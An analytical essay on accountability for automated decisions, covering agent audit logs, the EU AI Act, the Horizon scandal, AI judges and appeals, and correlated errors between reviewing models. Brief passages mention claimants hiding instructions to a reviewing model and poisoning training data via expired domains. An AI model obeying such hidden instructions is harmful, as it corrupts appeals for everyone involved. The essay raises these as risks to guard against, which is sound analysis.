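An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, often by calling other software. An agent that handled Taylor's application might search court records, send the results to a second model for matching, use a third to summarize her file, and then draft the refusal. An error at any step can determine the outcome. If the agent takes 40 steps and each has an independent 99 percent chance of leaving a full record, the chance of a complete audit trail is about 67 percent.

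Running the decision again is harder too. The court database may have changed since the refusal, so the record must include what each search returned at the time. Even that may not be enough for a counterfactual test. If Taylor changes her middle initial, the agent may run a new search that has no stored result. The agency would then have to use today's database, and couldn't be sure whether the initial or the newer data had changed the outcome.

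Researchers proposed several formats for agent records in 2026. Brandes describes one called TRACE, which has fields for an agent's claim, its evidence and the objections to it. TRACE allows no lasting change without a record. Its checks can show that the fields are consistent with each other, but not that they are true.

In another 2026 paper, Zhao and colleagues examine when anyone can verify a claim such as "a person approves every external email". They conclude that the policy, the records that would settle the claim and the people who write those records must all be fixed in advance. They also show that a log written only by the organization under audit can't prove that nothing is missing, so an auditor needs at least one record from someone else. Suppose an agency produces 500 approvals, all genuine and unaltered, but the email provider's log shows that the agent sent 512 emails. Twelve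 went out without approval, and checking the agency's log alone would not have revealed them.

### Legal duties and missing evidence

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs are meant to help identify risks and monitor how the system works in use. The article sets minimum contents only for logs of remote biometric identification, which must include, among other things, the database searched and the people who verified a match. A benefits system could probably comply with logs that leave most of Brandes's ten questions unanswered.

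Article 19 requires developers to keep these logs, and Article 26 requires deployers to keep them. Both set a minimum of six months unless other law provides otherwise, and both cover only logs under the organization's control.

These duties don't apply yet. The AI part of the Digital Omnibus entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used for employment and access to essential services, from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. The rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products now apply from August 2, 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Systems already on the market also have a grace period, so a private lender could keep using an older system without these logs as long as its design doesn't change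 significantly.

Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 requires records to be kept for three years and takes effect eleven months before the main European date. The longer period matters because people often discover mistakes late. If Taylor learns about the false conviction only when a second landlord refuses her, a year after the first, a log kept for six months will be gone.

Keeping records longer doesn't help if the organization never had the evidence. Piernot explains in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that the company with the legal duty to explain a decision often controls only part of the system. Its logs often show what went into the AI service and what came out, but they may omit the model version, the instructions it received, the documents it retrieved and the thresholds that turned its output into a decision. Suppliers also update or replace their models, so a system tested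 in the spring may behave differently by autumn.

Article 26 covers only logs under an organization's control, which makes this worse, because an agency can comply and still be unable to reconstruct Taylor's refusal. A better rule would make the agency bear the risk of missing evidence. Stewart proposes this, and the tribunal in Air Canada's case did much the same when it held the airline's lack of evidence against it. If an agency lost every appeal in which it couldn't produce the record, it would insist on access to its suppliers' records before signing a contract.

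### Post Office Horizon

The British Post Office's Horizon system is the main test of what happens when institutions trust records. Horizon was ordinary accounting software, not AI, and the Post Office began installing it widely in 1999. It was used by subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run local branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office demanded the money from the subpostmaster and in many cases prosecuted.

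A change in the law had just made such prosecutions easier. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, computer records were inadmissible unless the prosecution showed that the computer had been working properly. As the Law Gazette recounts, the Post Office supported repealing this rule, the Law Commission recommended repeal in 1997, and it took effect in 2000. Courts then presumed that a computer had worked correctly unless there was evidence that it hadn't. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) sums this up as "the computer is always right", unless someone can show otherwise.

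Subpostmasters could rarely disprove a shortfall reported by Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system. They could see the shortfall on their screens, but Fujitsu, which ran the system, held the list of known errors. Fujitsu's staff could also change branch accounts remotely, so a subpostmaster's records could include transactions the subpostmaster had not made. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people of theft, fraud or false accounting on evidence from Horizon.

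Fujitsu kept an audit trail of detailed transaction data, which the Post Office could request. When the Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in April 2021, it found that the Post Office had often failed to obtain or disclose this data. The Post Office had charged Jo Hamilton, whose conviction was among the 39, with theft even though its own investigator had found no evidence that she stole anything. It dropped that charge after she admitted false accounting, on the understanding that she would repay the money and not blame Horizon.

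Seema Misra did blame Horizon at her trial in 2010. She had her own expert, and her lawyers repeatedly asked for more data. A Fujitsu engineer gave evidence in support of the system, and the jury convicted Misra. She went to prison while pregnant. In 2013, a lawyer warned the Post Office that the engineer had not told the courts about bugs he knew of, but Misra's conviction stood until 2021. Her trial met every requirement for questioning in the accountability reply, including a hearing, a witness under cross-examination and independent decision-makers. It failed because the other side held the information that would have made the questions effective.

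Horizon therefore counts against relying on records and against assuming that human officials will question a computer. A false record that people presume to be true can be worse than no record, and investigators, prosecutors, judges and juries had more than fifteen years in which to question Horizon. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, counts 90 convictions in the eleven years before Horizon, so the rate rose from about eight a year to more than fifty. Someone at the Post Office might have asked whether so many subpostmasters had suddenly become thieves, but they could also have concluded that Horizon was catching people the old system had missed.

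Defenders of human decision-makers can rightly reply that the Post Office was a poor judge of its own software, since it was the supposed victim, the investigator and often the prosecutor. This is a reason to want reviewers from outside the organization. But the judges and juries were independent, and most of them accepted the records too.

A group of 555 subpostmasters sued the Post Office and obtained Fujitsu's internal records of errors. In December 2019, the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could cause shortfalls. The records that cleared the subpostmasters had existed for years, but it took a court case to get them. The group settled for £57.75 million, most of which went on the costs of the litigation. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute in May 2024.

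### Reforming the presumption

The presumption that computers work correctly still applies in England and Wales, although the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on changing it in January 2025. A strict replacement rule could force prosecutors to prove the reliability of every phone that sent a text message. Lawal, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to Call for Evidence*, suggested matching the scrutiny to the type of system and making the prosecution prove reliability.

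Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records a House of Lords debate on March 10 in which Baroness Chakrabarti proposed abolishing the presumption. Her amendment would have let courts admit computer evidence only if nobody challenged it, nobody reasonably could, or the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Lord Arbuthnot, a longtime campaigner for the subpostmasters, said he had the impression that the minister preferred to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts handle cases. Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment.

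The rules have not yet filled the gap. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), most of which took effect on October 5, did not change the parts on hearsay and expert evidence. The committee may also lack the power to do what campaigners want. Members agreed at its *Meeting on Friday 12th June, 2026* (2026) that the rules can't determine whether expert evidence is admissible, because that is a matter for the common law. The presumption about computers is also a common-law rule. New rules could require prosecutors to disclose more about a system, but removing the presumption would probably take a statute or a ruling by a senior court.

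Other countries are stricter, according to a letter from the minister that Arbuthnot described to the Lords. In Germany, for example, a system must meet formal test protocols before a court can rely on its output. In American federal courts, a proposed Rule 707 would hold some machine-generated evidence to the standards for expert witnesses, but the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2026) recommended no action on it for now, with further study planned. Utah adopted its own rule on machine-generated evidence in March 2026.

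The government has argued that changing the presumption would not have stopped the Post Office from misleading the courts. DIGIT reports that it blames the convictions on deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence. The argument has some merit, because even under the old section 69, the House of Lords had accepted a store detective's word that a till was working, and Fujitsu's engineers would presumably have given the same assurance about Horizon. But a prosecutor who has to prove reliability must look for evidence of it, and might find the list of errors.

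Information about old systems can also be hard to obtain. Before Horizon, some branches used a program called Capture, which also produced false shortfalls. Lord Beamish told the Lords that when he first raised it, the Post Office said it had no information about the system, and campaigners had to piece together how it worked. According to Parallel Parliament, he also complained that the Post Office was opposing the first Capture case to reach the Court of Appeal. The woman convicted in that case has died, and her elderly husband is still waiting for the result.

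In the same debate, Baroness Kidron asked how anyone can contest computer evidence without proper access to the system that produced it. Under a reform that met her concern, defendants would get the list of known errors, the software's change history and the raw data for their own case, along with funding for an expert to read them. Someone appealing a benefits decision needs much the same things, but an agency could provide them more cheaply by letting an independent reviewer examine the system once and using the findings in every appeal.

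## Appeals decided by AI

A complete record of Taylor's refusal helps her only if someone reads it and can reverse the decision. An AI system with authority to rule on appeals could do both. If she sent her papers to the agency in the evening, the system could compare them with the court record, find that the conviction belongs to someone else and reopen her application within minutes.

AI reviews are faster than human ones, but their lower cost matters more because cost determines who gets a review at all. Only about one in nine Medicare Advantage refusals leads to an appeal. If a human review costs $30 and an AI review costs 50 cents, reviewing all 4.1 million refusals from 2024 would cost $123 million with humans and about $2 million with AI. Insurers could then afford to review every refusal without waiting for an appeal, which would help patients who are too ill to appeal or don't know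 they can.

A single model could also apply the same standard to everyone. The asylum judges that Tasioulas mentions differed so widely that an applicant's future depended heavily on which judge got the file. A consistent reviewer would also let people find out in advance how it would decide their case. In *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, Kieffaber (2026) imagines a new country in 2030 where human legislators write the laws and a state-sponsored language model called "Judge.AI" applies them and gives advisory opinions. Someone on benefits there could ask, before taking a weekend job, whether they would lose their payments.

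### Volokh's test for an AI judge

None of this will persuade someone who thinks a machine can't judge. Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, answers that we should evaluate a system by what it produces, not how it produces it. He argues that we should in principle accept an AI system as a judge if its opinions are as good as those of the judges it would replace and its makers can protect it against hacking.

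Volokh proposes testing an AI judge through a contest. The AI system and, say, ten average human judges each write opinions in the same ten cases, and a panel of experts evaluates the opinions without knowing which ones the AI wrote. The system passes if it does at least as well as the average human contestant. It doesn't have to match the best judges, because courts can't staff every bench with them. For a seat on a supreme court, though, the human contestants should be the kind of people who usually get that job.

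The panel would judge opinions by how persuasive it finds them. Volokh chooses persuasion over correctness because experts disagree about the correct answer, and a panel member who finds an opinion persuasive has concluded that its result is right. The software could apply the same test by writing the best opinion it can for each possible result and adopting the one it estimates would be most persuasive. It could start by drafting opinions for human judges, and courts could let it decide cases if judges consistently adopted its drafts.

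Testing findings of fact requires a different contest, in which the organizers already know the truth, perhaps because conclusive evidence turned up later. Taylor's appeal depends on a question of fact, whose conviction it is, so she would learn more from this contest than from the other about whether to trust an AI reviewer.

One objection is that a persuasive opinion may be manipulative. Volokh replies that the panel would consist of retired judges with decades of experience in resisting manipulation by lawyers. But a reader can't tell from experience whether a citation is real. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, had 15 models answer 737 questions in their own words. How relevant an answer seemed was almost uncorrelated with whether it was correct (0.08), and only about half of the legal rules the models cited were the right ones.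 The models had no internet access, and a court would presumably give its system a legal database. Even so, Volokh's panel would need time to check the sources as well as read the opinions.

Choosing the most persuasive opinion could also favor results that are easy to defend on paper, such as a ruling that the applicant missed the deadline. An opinion that excuses her because the agency wrote to an old address has to establish more facts and may leave a reader less certain. An opinion that never mentions the address might even persuade the panel, so its members need the whole file.

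Long opinions have also served as rough evidence that somebody spent time on a case. Re (2024), in *Artificial Authorship and Judicial Opinions*, predicts that AI will make opinions easier to produce and often less deliberative. If so, a claimant who receives ten careful-sounding pages can no longer infer that her appeal got much attention.

The hardest problem for Volokh's test is that it compares an AI system with one average judge, even though the system might replace hundreds of judges. Judges don't all make the same mistakes, so an appeal from one to another can correct some of them. A model that decides both the claim and the appeal may repeat its own mistakes, even if it is as good as the average judge.

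### Experiments with AI judges

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war-crimes case that other researchers had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. The four versions of the case varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. Law students had responded in much the same way, while the federal judges had responded to sympathy rather than precedent. Posner and Saran tried several ways of prompting the model to behave more like the judges, but none worked.

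It isn't obvious that the judges decided better than GPT-4o, since a defendant with an unappealing life story might well prefer the model. Posner has since suggested, in a lecture reported by the University of Chicago Law School, that GPT-4o's formalism may be a weakness, and asked whether anyone would want law students as judges. Models learn law from published opinions, which give the official reasons for decisions and leave out much of what influenced the judges. Posner also notes that judges work within a hierarchy of courts and respond to political and social pressure, which would be difficult to reproduce in software.

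In benefits appeals, formalism would help some people and hurt others. A formalist reviewer might have stopped Robodebt, because the law didn't allow the government to average people's income. But a reviewer who can be persuaded would be better for someone who needs an exception, or who wants to argue, as Taylor might, that the agency's rule is unfair.

Like GPT-4o, the models tested in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) are old. They took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. On average, 72 percent of their factual statements were correct, but their legal reasoning scored below 40 percent. Judges who read the answers said of one model's work that "it looks legitimate until you read it carefully". This partly supports Volokh, since the judges read carefully and weren't fooled. But when the researchers had another language model grade the answers, its grades differed substantially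 from the human ones. An automated appeal also relies on one model to assess another's work, so this result matters even if current models would pass the exam.

### Why a second model may repeat the first one's errors

Suppose one model decides 10,000 claims and gets 600 wrong, and a second model reviews them all. If the second model errs on 4 percent of claims, independently of the first, it catches 576 of the 600 errors. If it instead repeats 60 percent of the first model's errors, it catches only 240. Its overall error rate could be 4 percent in both cases. The difference is how often it errs on the same claims as the first model.

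Recent measurements suggest that 60 percent is not a pessimistic guess. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked three models from different companies (GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) to pick the better answer in each of 400 pairs. The models were right about 92 percent of the time on average. When one was wrong, another was also wrong 64 percent of the time, which is 7.7 times the rate expected if their errors were independent. On a second dataset, about safety, the figure was 72 percent, though the models also made many more errors there.

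Another often-quoted figure comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025). On one leaderboard, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Random choice among the wrong answers would give 33 percent. This is evidence that models share misconceptions, but because it covers only questions both models got wrong, it doesn't measure how often a second model will repeat a first model's error. In an appeal with only two possible results, two models that are both wrong always agree.

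Adding more models to a panel helps less when their errors are correlated. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related, then calculated how many independent voters the panel was worth. The formula divides the number of voters, *k*, by 1 + (*k* − 1)*r*, where *r* is the average correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.391, the nine models were worth 2.18 independent voters. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, whereas nine independent voters of the same quality would almost never be unanimous and wrong. The corresponding figure for human annotators was 5.79 effective votes, but the comparison favors people because Kohli counted the majority view of human annotators as the right answer.

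The same thing happens with legal questions. On 305 multiple-choice questions about Colombian law, Manrique and colleagues found that models that erred chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. On 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 percent. The best single model scored 90.5 percent, so an agency would have done better using that model alone than taking the majority vote.

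Using an AI reviewer from another company is therefore a weak safeguard. Using a different kind of software may not be enough either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a system built to make decisions.

An agency could instead test candidates for independence before choosing one. The most direct way is to run them on old cases with known answers and count the errors they share with the first model. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, offer an indirect way that needs no such cases. For every pair among 38 models, they used a compression program to measure how much structure the two models' writing shared. The least similar pairs failed together more often than chance would produce, but the excess was about half that of the most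 similar pairs.

Weaker models can also be more independent in their errors. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies, but only 0.07 between leading models and small open ones. The small models were right only about two-thirds of the time, so one that could reverse decisions would wrongly reverse about a third of the correct ones. It would be more useful for flagging disputed cases and sending them to a person.

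These tests gave every model the same information, but an appeal often adds new information. If Taylor supplies her date of birth, even the model that refused her might identify that the conviction isn't hers. Shared errors are more dangerous when both models have all the facts and misjudge them, for instance by giving too little weight to a doctor's description of chronic pain. People aren't fully independent reviewers either, as shown by the many juries that trusted Horizon.

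### Where the rules keep a person involved

Under European law, users can complain to an online platform that removes their post or suspends their account, and the platform must reverse the decision if the complaint shows it was wrong. Article 20(6) of the Digital Services Act, as reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, forbids platforms to decide these complaints by automated means alone and requires suitably qualified staff to supervise the decisions. The original removal can be fully automated, but the law requires human involvement at the appeal, where the accountability argument most clearly supports it.

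"Supervision" is a vague word, since an employee could supervise 50,000 automated rulings a day without reading any of them. Article 20(6) also doesn't set out how much time or evidence the staff must have, and users can't see what happened to their complaint inside the company. The European Parliament's *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)*, a written question to the European Commission, asks how the Commission checks compliance with the article and cites a report that proceedings often went without a decision for more than 90 or even 180 days. Delay is the strongest argument against the rule, because a shopkeeper whose account stays suspended for six months may lose the business before anyone qualified looks at the complaint.

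Platforms must also tell users about out-of-court bodies that can hear the dispute next. Those bodies are independent of the platform, but their decisions aren't binding, so a user who wins there still depends on the platform to restore the post.

American arbitration has reached a similar arrangement by contract. The American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (November 2025) announced a system for two-party construction disputes that need no live witnesses. It makes first decisions rather than hearing appeals, but it is one of the closest things to an AI judge with real cases. According to the association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, both parties must agree to use the system and confirm that it has summarized their submissions accurately before it analyzes the evidence, applies the law and drafts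 an award with citations to the record. A human arbitrator then revises the draft where necessary and issues it.

The confirmation step is a good idea that benefits agencies could copy. If Taylor could correct the software's summary of her case before anyone relied on it, a reviewer who read only the summary would be less likely to miss her best point. Otherwise, the human arbitrator is in much the same position as a Nevada referee, though a referee has usually heard the witnesses.

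The American Arbitration Association (2025) advertised savings of at least 35 percent in cost and 20 to 25 percent in time. It published these figures before the system launched, so they must be estimates. As of March 2026, the system had issued no awards, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). The human signature may also be legally necessary. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* reports doubts about whether American courts could enforce an award under the Federal Arbitration Act if no person had signed off on it.

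### Letting AI grant appeals but not refuse them

A compromise would let software grant an appeal but never refuse one. The reviewing model would read the file and any new evidence. If it found that the claimant should win, the agency would pay at once, sooner than if a person had to review the appeal. Otherwise the file would go to a human reviewer, who would decide it from the beginning, so anyone who lost could question a person who had considered their case. Buijsman's insurer follows the same idea for claims, which its software can pay but only employees can refuse.

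Lat, in *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them (Yet)*, suggests a different order for minor cases, in which an AI judge rules first, if all parties consent, and the loser can appeal to a human judge. Lat was about to contest a traffic ticket and would gladly have accepted an immediate ruling from a "judge-bot". This order is reasonable for a traffic ticket, but it requires the loser to file an appeal, and judging by the Medicare figures, many people won't. Under the grant-only design, the file goes to a person without the claimant having to do anything.

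How well the design works depends on the share of appeals that should succeed. Suppose the model grants 40 percent of the appeals that should succeed and 5 percent of those that should fail. In Medicare Advantage, about 800 of every 1,000 appeals succeed. If those are the appeals that should succeed, the model would rightly grant 320 and wrongly grant 10, reducing the human caseload by about a third.

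Now suppose that insurers use the same model to review every refusal. In the inspector general's sample, only 13 percent of refusals were wrong, or 130 in 1,000. The model would rightly reverse 52 of those and wrongly reverse about 44 others, and people would still have to review the other 900 or more. AI appeals were attractive because they could review everyone's case automatically, but this design saves little human work, and almost half of the reversals are mistakes. The agency could send people only the cases that somebody appealed, but then claimants who never appealed would get no human review.

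Mistaken grants are also hard to discover, since winners won't complain. Claimants, or companies that write appeals for them, would learn which phrases lead the model to propose a grant. Some might hide instructions to the model in their documents. The agency should therefore send a random sample of the proposed grants to its human reviewers, mixed in with the other files and without the model's verdict. This would catch some mistaken grants. It would also make reviewers less likely to assume that the model had found no grounds for granting the appeals they see, an assumption that might incline them to refuse.

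The grant-only design makes little sense when one person's win is another's loss. In a construction dispute, for example, the owner pays any award to the builder. If software restores a post that a user says is harmless, the person the post defames has lost without a human decision. Article 20(6) covers decisions to uphold complaints as well as decisions to reject them, so a platform couldn't let software grant appeals on its own.

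### Who chooses and adjusts the reviewing model

An agency that chooses its own reviewing model can influence thousands of appeals without interfering in any of them. Suppose it tests five models on the same past appeals, and they grant between 20 and 35 percent. All five models might be defensible, but an agency with a tight budget has a reason to buy the strictest. In *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, Rizner argues that choosing a model has become an exercise of legal judgment. Rizner writes about contract law, where people have long disagreed about whether a contract is a promise one ought to keep or an option to perform or pay damages. If different models' outputs tend toward different answers, whoever picks the model partly decides the question.

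An AI tribunal's rulings would depend on its instructions as much as on the model. A model told to apply the welfare statute might have rejected Robodebt's debts, whereas one told to check whether officials had followed the department's procedure would probably have upheld them. Australia's government couldn't tell tribunal member Terry Carney which question to answer, but it could have told a model, and changed the instructions the day after an unwelcome ruling. Governments can also put pressure on human tribunal members, for example by declining to reappoint them, but that takes longer and other people usually notice.

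Models can also change in ways their designers didn't choose. Katherine Forrest, a former federal judge quoted by Lat, warns of "model drift", in which a system moves away from its intended values. At an event described in Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT Replace Judges?*, a panelist cited research by Google scientists suggesting that an outsider could plant a false fact in a model's training data by spending as little as $60 on expired web domains.

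The body that hears appeals should therefore choose the model, write its instructions and approve every update, with no involvement from the agency whose decisions are under review. Abiri's conditions for human reviewers apply here too, so the agency shouldn't decide which cases or records the model receives. Before each update, the appeals body could run the new version on a fixed set of old cases, kept secret from the agency, and publish how many results changed. If the old version had granted 30 percent of those appeals and the new one granted 22 percent, someone would have to explain the difference.

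That person would be answerable for the whole system, much as a senior manager is. Software can let an individual claimant contest a decision, because it can change a wrong one, but she still needs a person if she wants someone to defend the decision to her.

### Human review as a privilege

If software decides most appeals, people with money may keep access to humans. Lévesque's *Analog Privilege* defines analog privilege as the unearned ability to avoid AI and get personalized human treatment. On social media, for example, governments and prominent users escape the crude automated moderation that ordinary users face. Predictive systems may flag poor families for possible child mistreatment when they seek publicly funded mental health care, while richer families who pay private therapists for the same conditions stay out of the data.

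Appeals could divide in the same way without anyone intending it. An agency might offer a free AI appeal within minutes, or a human hearing after eight months for people who file the right form. Claimants who need rent money this week would take the AI appeal, while those with savings and a lawyer could afford to wait for the hearing. Sympathy influenced the judges in the war-crimes experiment but not GPT-4o, so a lawyer would request a human hearing for a sympathetic client and the AI appeal for a case with a strong technical argument. Having that choice would give these claimants an advantage even if the AI were more accurate on average.

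Human review already goes disproportionately to people who can afford a lawyer or time off work. A free AI appeal could narrow that gap, particularly for people who would otherwise have given up. It would widen the gap if agencies used it as an excuse to add fees, forms or long waits before a human hearing. The grant-only design avoids this by sending every appeal the software doesn't grant to a human reviewer, free of charge and without a further application. That works only if the agency employs enough reviewers to read the files.

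## Weighing accuracy against accountability

According to premise 4 of the accountability reply, the accountability a human decision-maker adds outweighs the accuracy lost. The size of that loss depends on the human's role. A person might decide every case alone, decide with an AI system's advice, or hear only the appeals, and each arrangement leaves a different number of people with wrong decisions.

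### What human involvement does to accuracy

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared experts' predictions, such as which parolees would reoffend, with those of simple statistical formulas. The formulas did at least as well in nearly all of them. Meehl allowed that people should sometimes overrule a formula. If a formula gives a 90 percent chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, anyone who learns that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore the prediction. But people who are free to overrule a formula tend to do so too often, for reasons much weaker than a broken leg.

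Modern experiments also test people and machines together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but about 0.23 standard deviations worse (Hedges' *g* = −0.23) than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

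The average combines two opposite results. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), but where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). In one set of experiments, people identified birds in photographs with 81 percent accuracy, the AI with 73 percent, and the two together with 90 percent. With fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 percent, the AI 73 percent, and the combination 69 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI. This is a problem for defenders of human decision-makers, because the accuracy objection applies only where the AI is already better, and that is where adding a person reduced performance. In more than 95 percent of the combinations they studied, a person made the final decision, as oversight laws usually require.

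Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, but generative AI has not changed the pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents find and analyze 420 newer papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included AI working alone, and the results varied so much that the average is a poor guide for any particular agency. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though this may reflect other differences between the experiments.

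*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organizations in Los Angeles on difficult questions about food assistance. Without help, they answered 49 percent correctly. Suggestions from a simulated chatbot that was right at least 96 percent of the time raised this to about 76 percent, still well below the chatbot's own accuracy. Wrong suggestions cut the caseworkers' accuracy on easy questions by two-thirds. These figures aren't error rates for benefits officials, because the caseworkers advise applicants rather than rule on claims and were asked not to look anything up.

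Bail judges also struggle to know when to overrule an algorithm. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of these overrides were no better than random. The other 10 percent did better than the algorithm, apparently because they made good use of information it lacked. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, notes that the sample had only 62 judges. It adds that the weaker judges were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, which are a poor predictor of misconduct before trial. A court could reserve the power to override for judges who use it well, but it would first have to identify them.

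The same review describes the first randomized field trial of a risk-assessment tool in court, which covered 1,891 cases. Judges who saw the recommendations followed them 70 percent of the time, but made no fewer errors about who would reoffend than judges who didn't see them. The recommendations may have added little to what the judges already knew, or the judges may have ignored them in the wrong cases.

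Accountability may cause some human errors. Albright studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases, which is consistent with the judges feeling less exposed to blame. This fits Tetlock and Mellers's warning that accountability can make people too cautious.

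Some evidence favors people. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026), eight unemployment adjudicators in Colorado wrote follow-up questions for claimants and employers, sometimes with an AI tool. The tool neither improved the questions on average nor saved significant time. But reviewers who didn't know who had written each draft preferred drafts edited by adjudicators over the AI's unedited drafts.

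The reviewers also preferred the questions adjudicators wrote without AI during the trial to those the agency had originally sent, by 56 percent to 26 percent. These adjudicators may have been unusually skilled, or may have done better because they had no backlog. If the lack of a backlog explains the difference, an agency could reduce its human error rate by hiring more staff.

An AI system's error rate also depends on how an agency sets it up. *Learning When Not to Decide* (Afane, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading AI platforms on unemployment cases based on Colorado's training materials. Some cases lacked a fact the law required, so the right response was to ask for more information. With a standard setup that supplied the relevant law and guidance, the platforms got only 15 percent of these cases right, because they usually ruled anyway. Telling them to hold back made them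 withhold decisions in clear cases too. Requiring the system to list any missing facts before deciding raised accuracy across all cases, including the clear ones, to 89 percent.

A study of unemployment insurance summarized in Digital Government Hub's *Complexity, errors, and administrative burdens* found that automation improved accuracy in simpler programs but could increase errors in complex ones. Human involvement can greatly reduce a bad system's errors but still leave far too many. In Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, Huq writes that about 85 percent of MIDAS's automated fraud findings were false (Pasquale's figure was 93 percent), compared with about 44 percent when officials worked with the system.

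### Huq's right to a well-calibrated machine decision

Huq tentatively proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" in place of a right to a human one. American courts judge accuracy across a whole procedure, which must keep errors to an acceptable level but need not get every case right. If a machine makes fewer errors overall, a right to accuracy can't support a right to a human decision.

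In machine learning, a model is calibrated if events it rates as 70 percent likely happen about 70 percent of the time. Huq uses the term more broadly, to require that a tool not rely on flawed training data, that it meet the industry's common standards of performance, and that it respect due process, privacy and equality. The industry standard is a weak requirement, since every vendor might sell a poor product. Huq sets a better test in Psyche, which would require designers to justify their choices in light of the best available technology. Regulators would enforce the right through compulsory audits or an ombudsman.

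Huq prefers audits partly because individual appeals can make outcomes worse. When the International Baccalaureate replaced its 2020 exams with estimated grades, some families were better placed to object than others. If wealthy parents challenge low grades that were correct, and a sympathetic reviewer raises those grades, the appeals add errors and benefit those who need help least.

But an audit gives no remedy to someone the system has already wrongly refused. Taylor could have received a well-calibrated decision and still been left without a home. Huq also cites Meehl to argue that adding human review to an algorithm tends to produce more mistakes. However, Meehl mainly compared experts with formulas, which is different from reviewing a refusal that someone has contested with new evidence.

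In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adams-Prassl (2026) is even more critical of the existing right. After considering its possible purposes, from accurate decisions to individual dignity, Adams-Prassl concludes that it "has failed on all counts" and argues that the law should stop relying on a human "in the loop", who takes part in each decision, and instead involve people before, after and above the loop. For example, people could decide whether to automate a benefit at all, hear the appeals, and supervise the system as a whole.

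"Failed on all counts" seems too strong, since Article 22 helped Uber drivers win in Amsterdam. But the drivers gained most from being able to contest what had happened to them, which involves humans after an automated decision rather than while it is being made.

### What counts as a better decision

Huq and Coglianese both want the better decision, whoever makes it. This assumes that we know which decision is better. Cox argues in *Hardwiring Hercules?* that we often don't, because of normative uncertainty, which is uncertainty about values or standards rather than facts. A housing official might know everything about an applicant's nine-year-old conviction and still be unsure how to weigh it against the applicant's need for a home.

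Cox's argument first weakens the case for human judges. A judge who responds rationally to this kind of uncertainty will struggle to give the kind of explanation critics demand of machines. Suppose a judge is 60 percent confident in one theory of punishment and 40 percent in another, and chooses a sentence tolerable under both. The choice is reasonable, but neither theory explains it.

The argument then weighs against machines, because most automation requires designers to settle in advance questions that should stay open, such as how many years a conviction counts. This applies less to a language model than to a scoring system, since a language model can weigh several considerations without a fixed formula. But measuring the model's error rate still requires a list of correct answers. If officials drew up that list, an error rate of 4 percent means that the model disagreed with those officials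 in 4 percent of cases.

Cox's point has little force when the question is whose conviction a court record describes, but a lot when it is whether that conviction should matter. Huq partly agrees and would not use machines for decisions with an ethical element. Many benefits decisions involve both kinds of question, so an accuracy figure may be reliable for one part of a decision and nearly meaningless for another.

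### A worked example

For decisions that do have a right answer, some simple arithmetic shows what a human costs at each stage. The number of wrongful denials left after appeals is

*N* × *e* × (1 − *a* × *r*)

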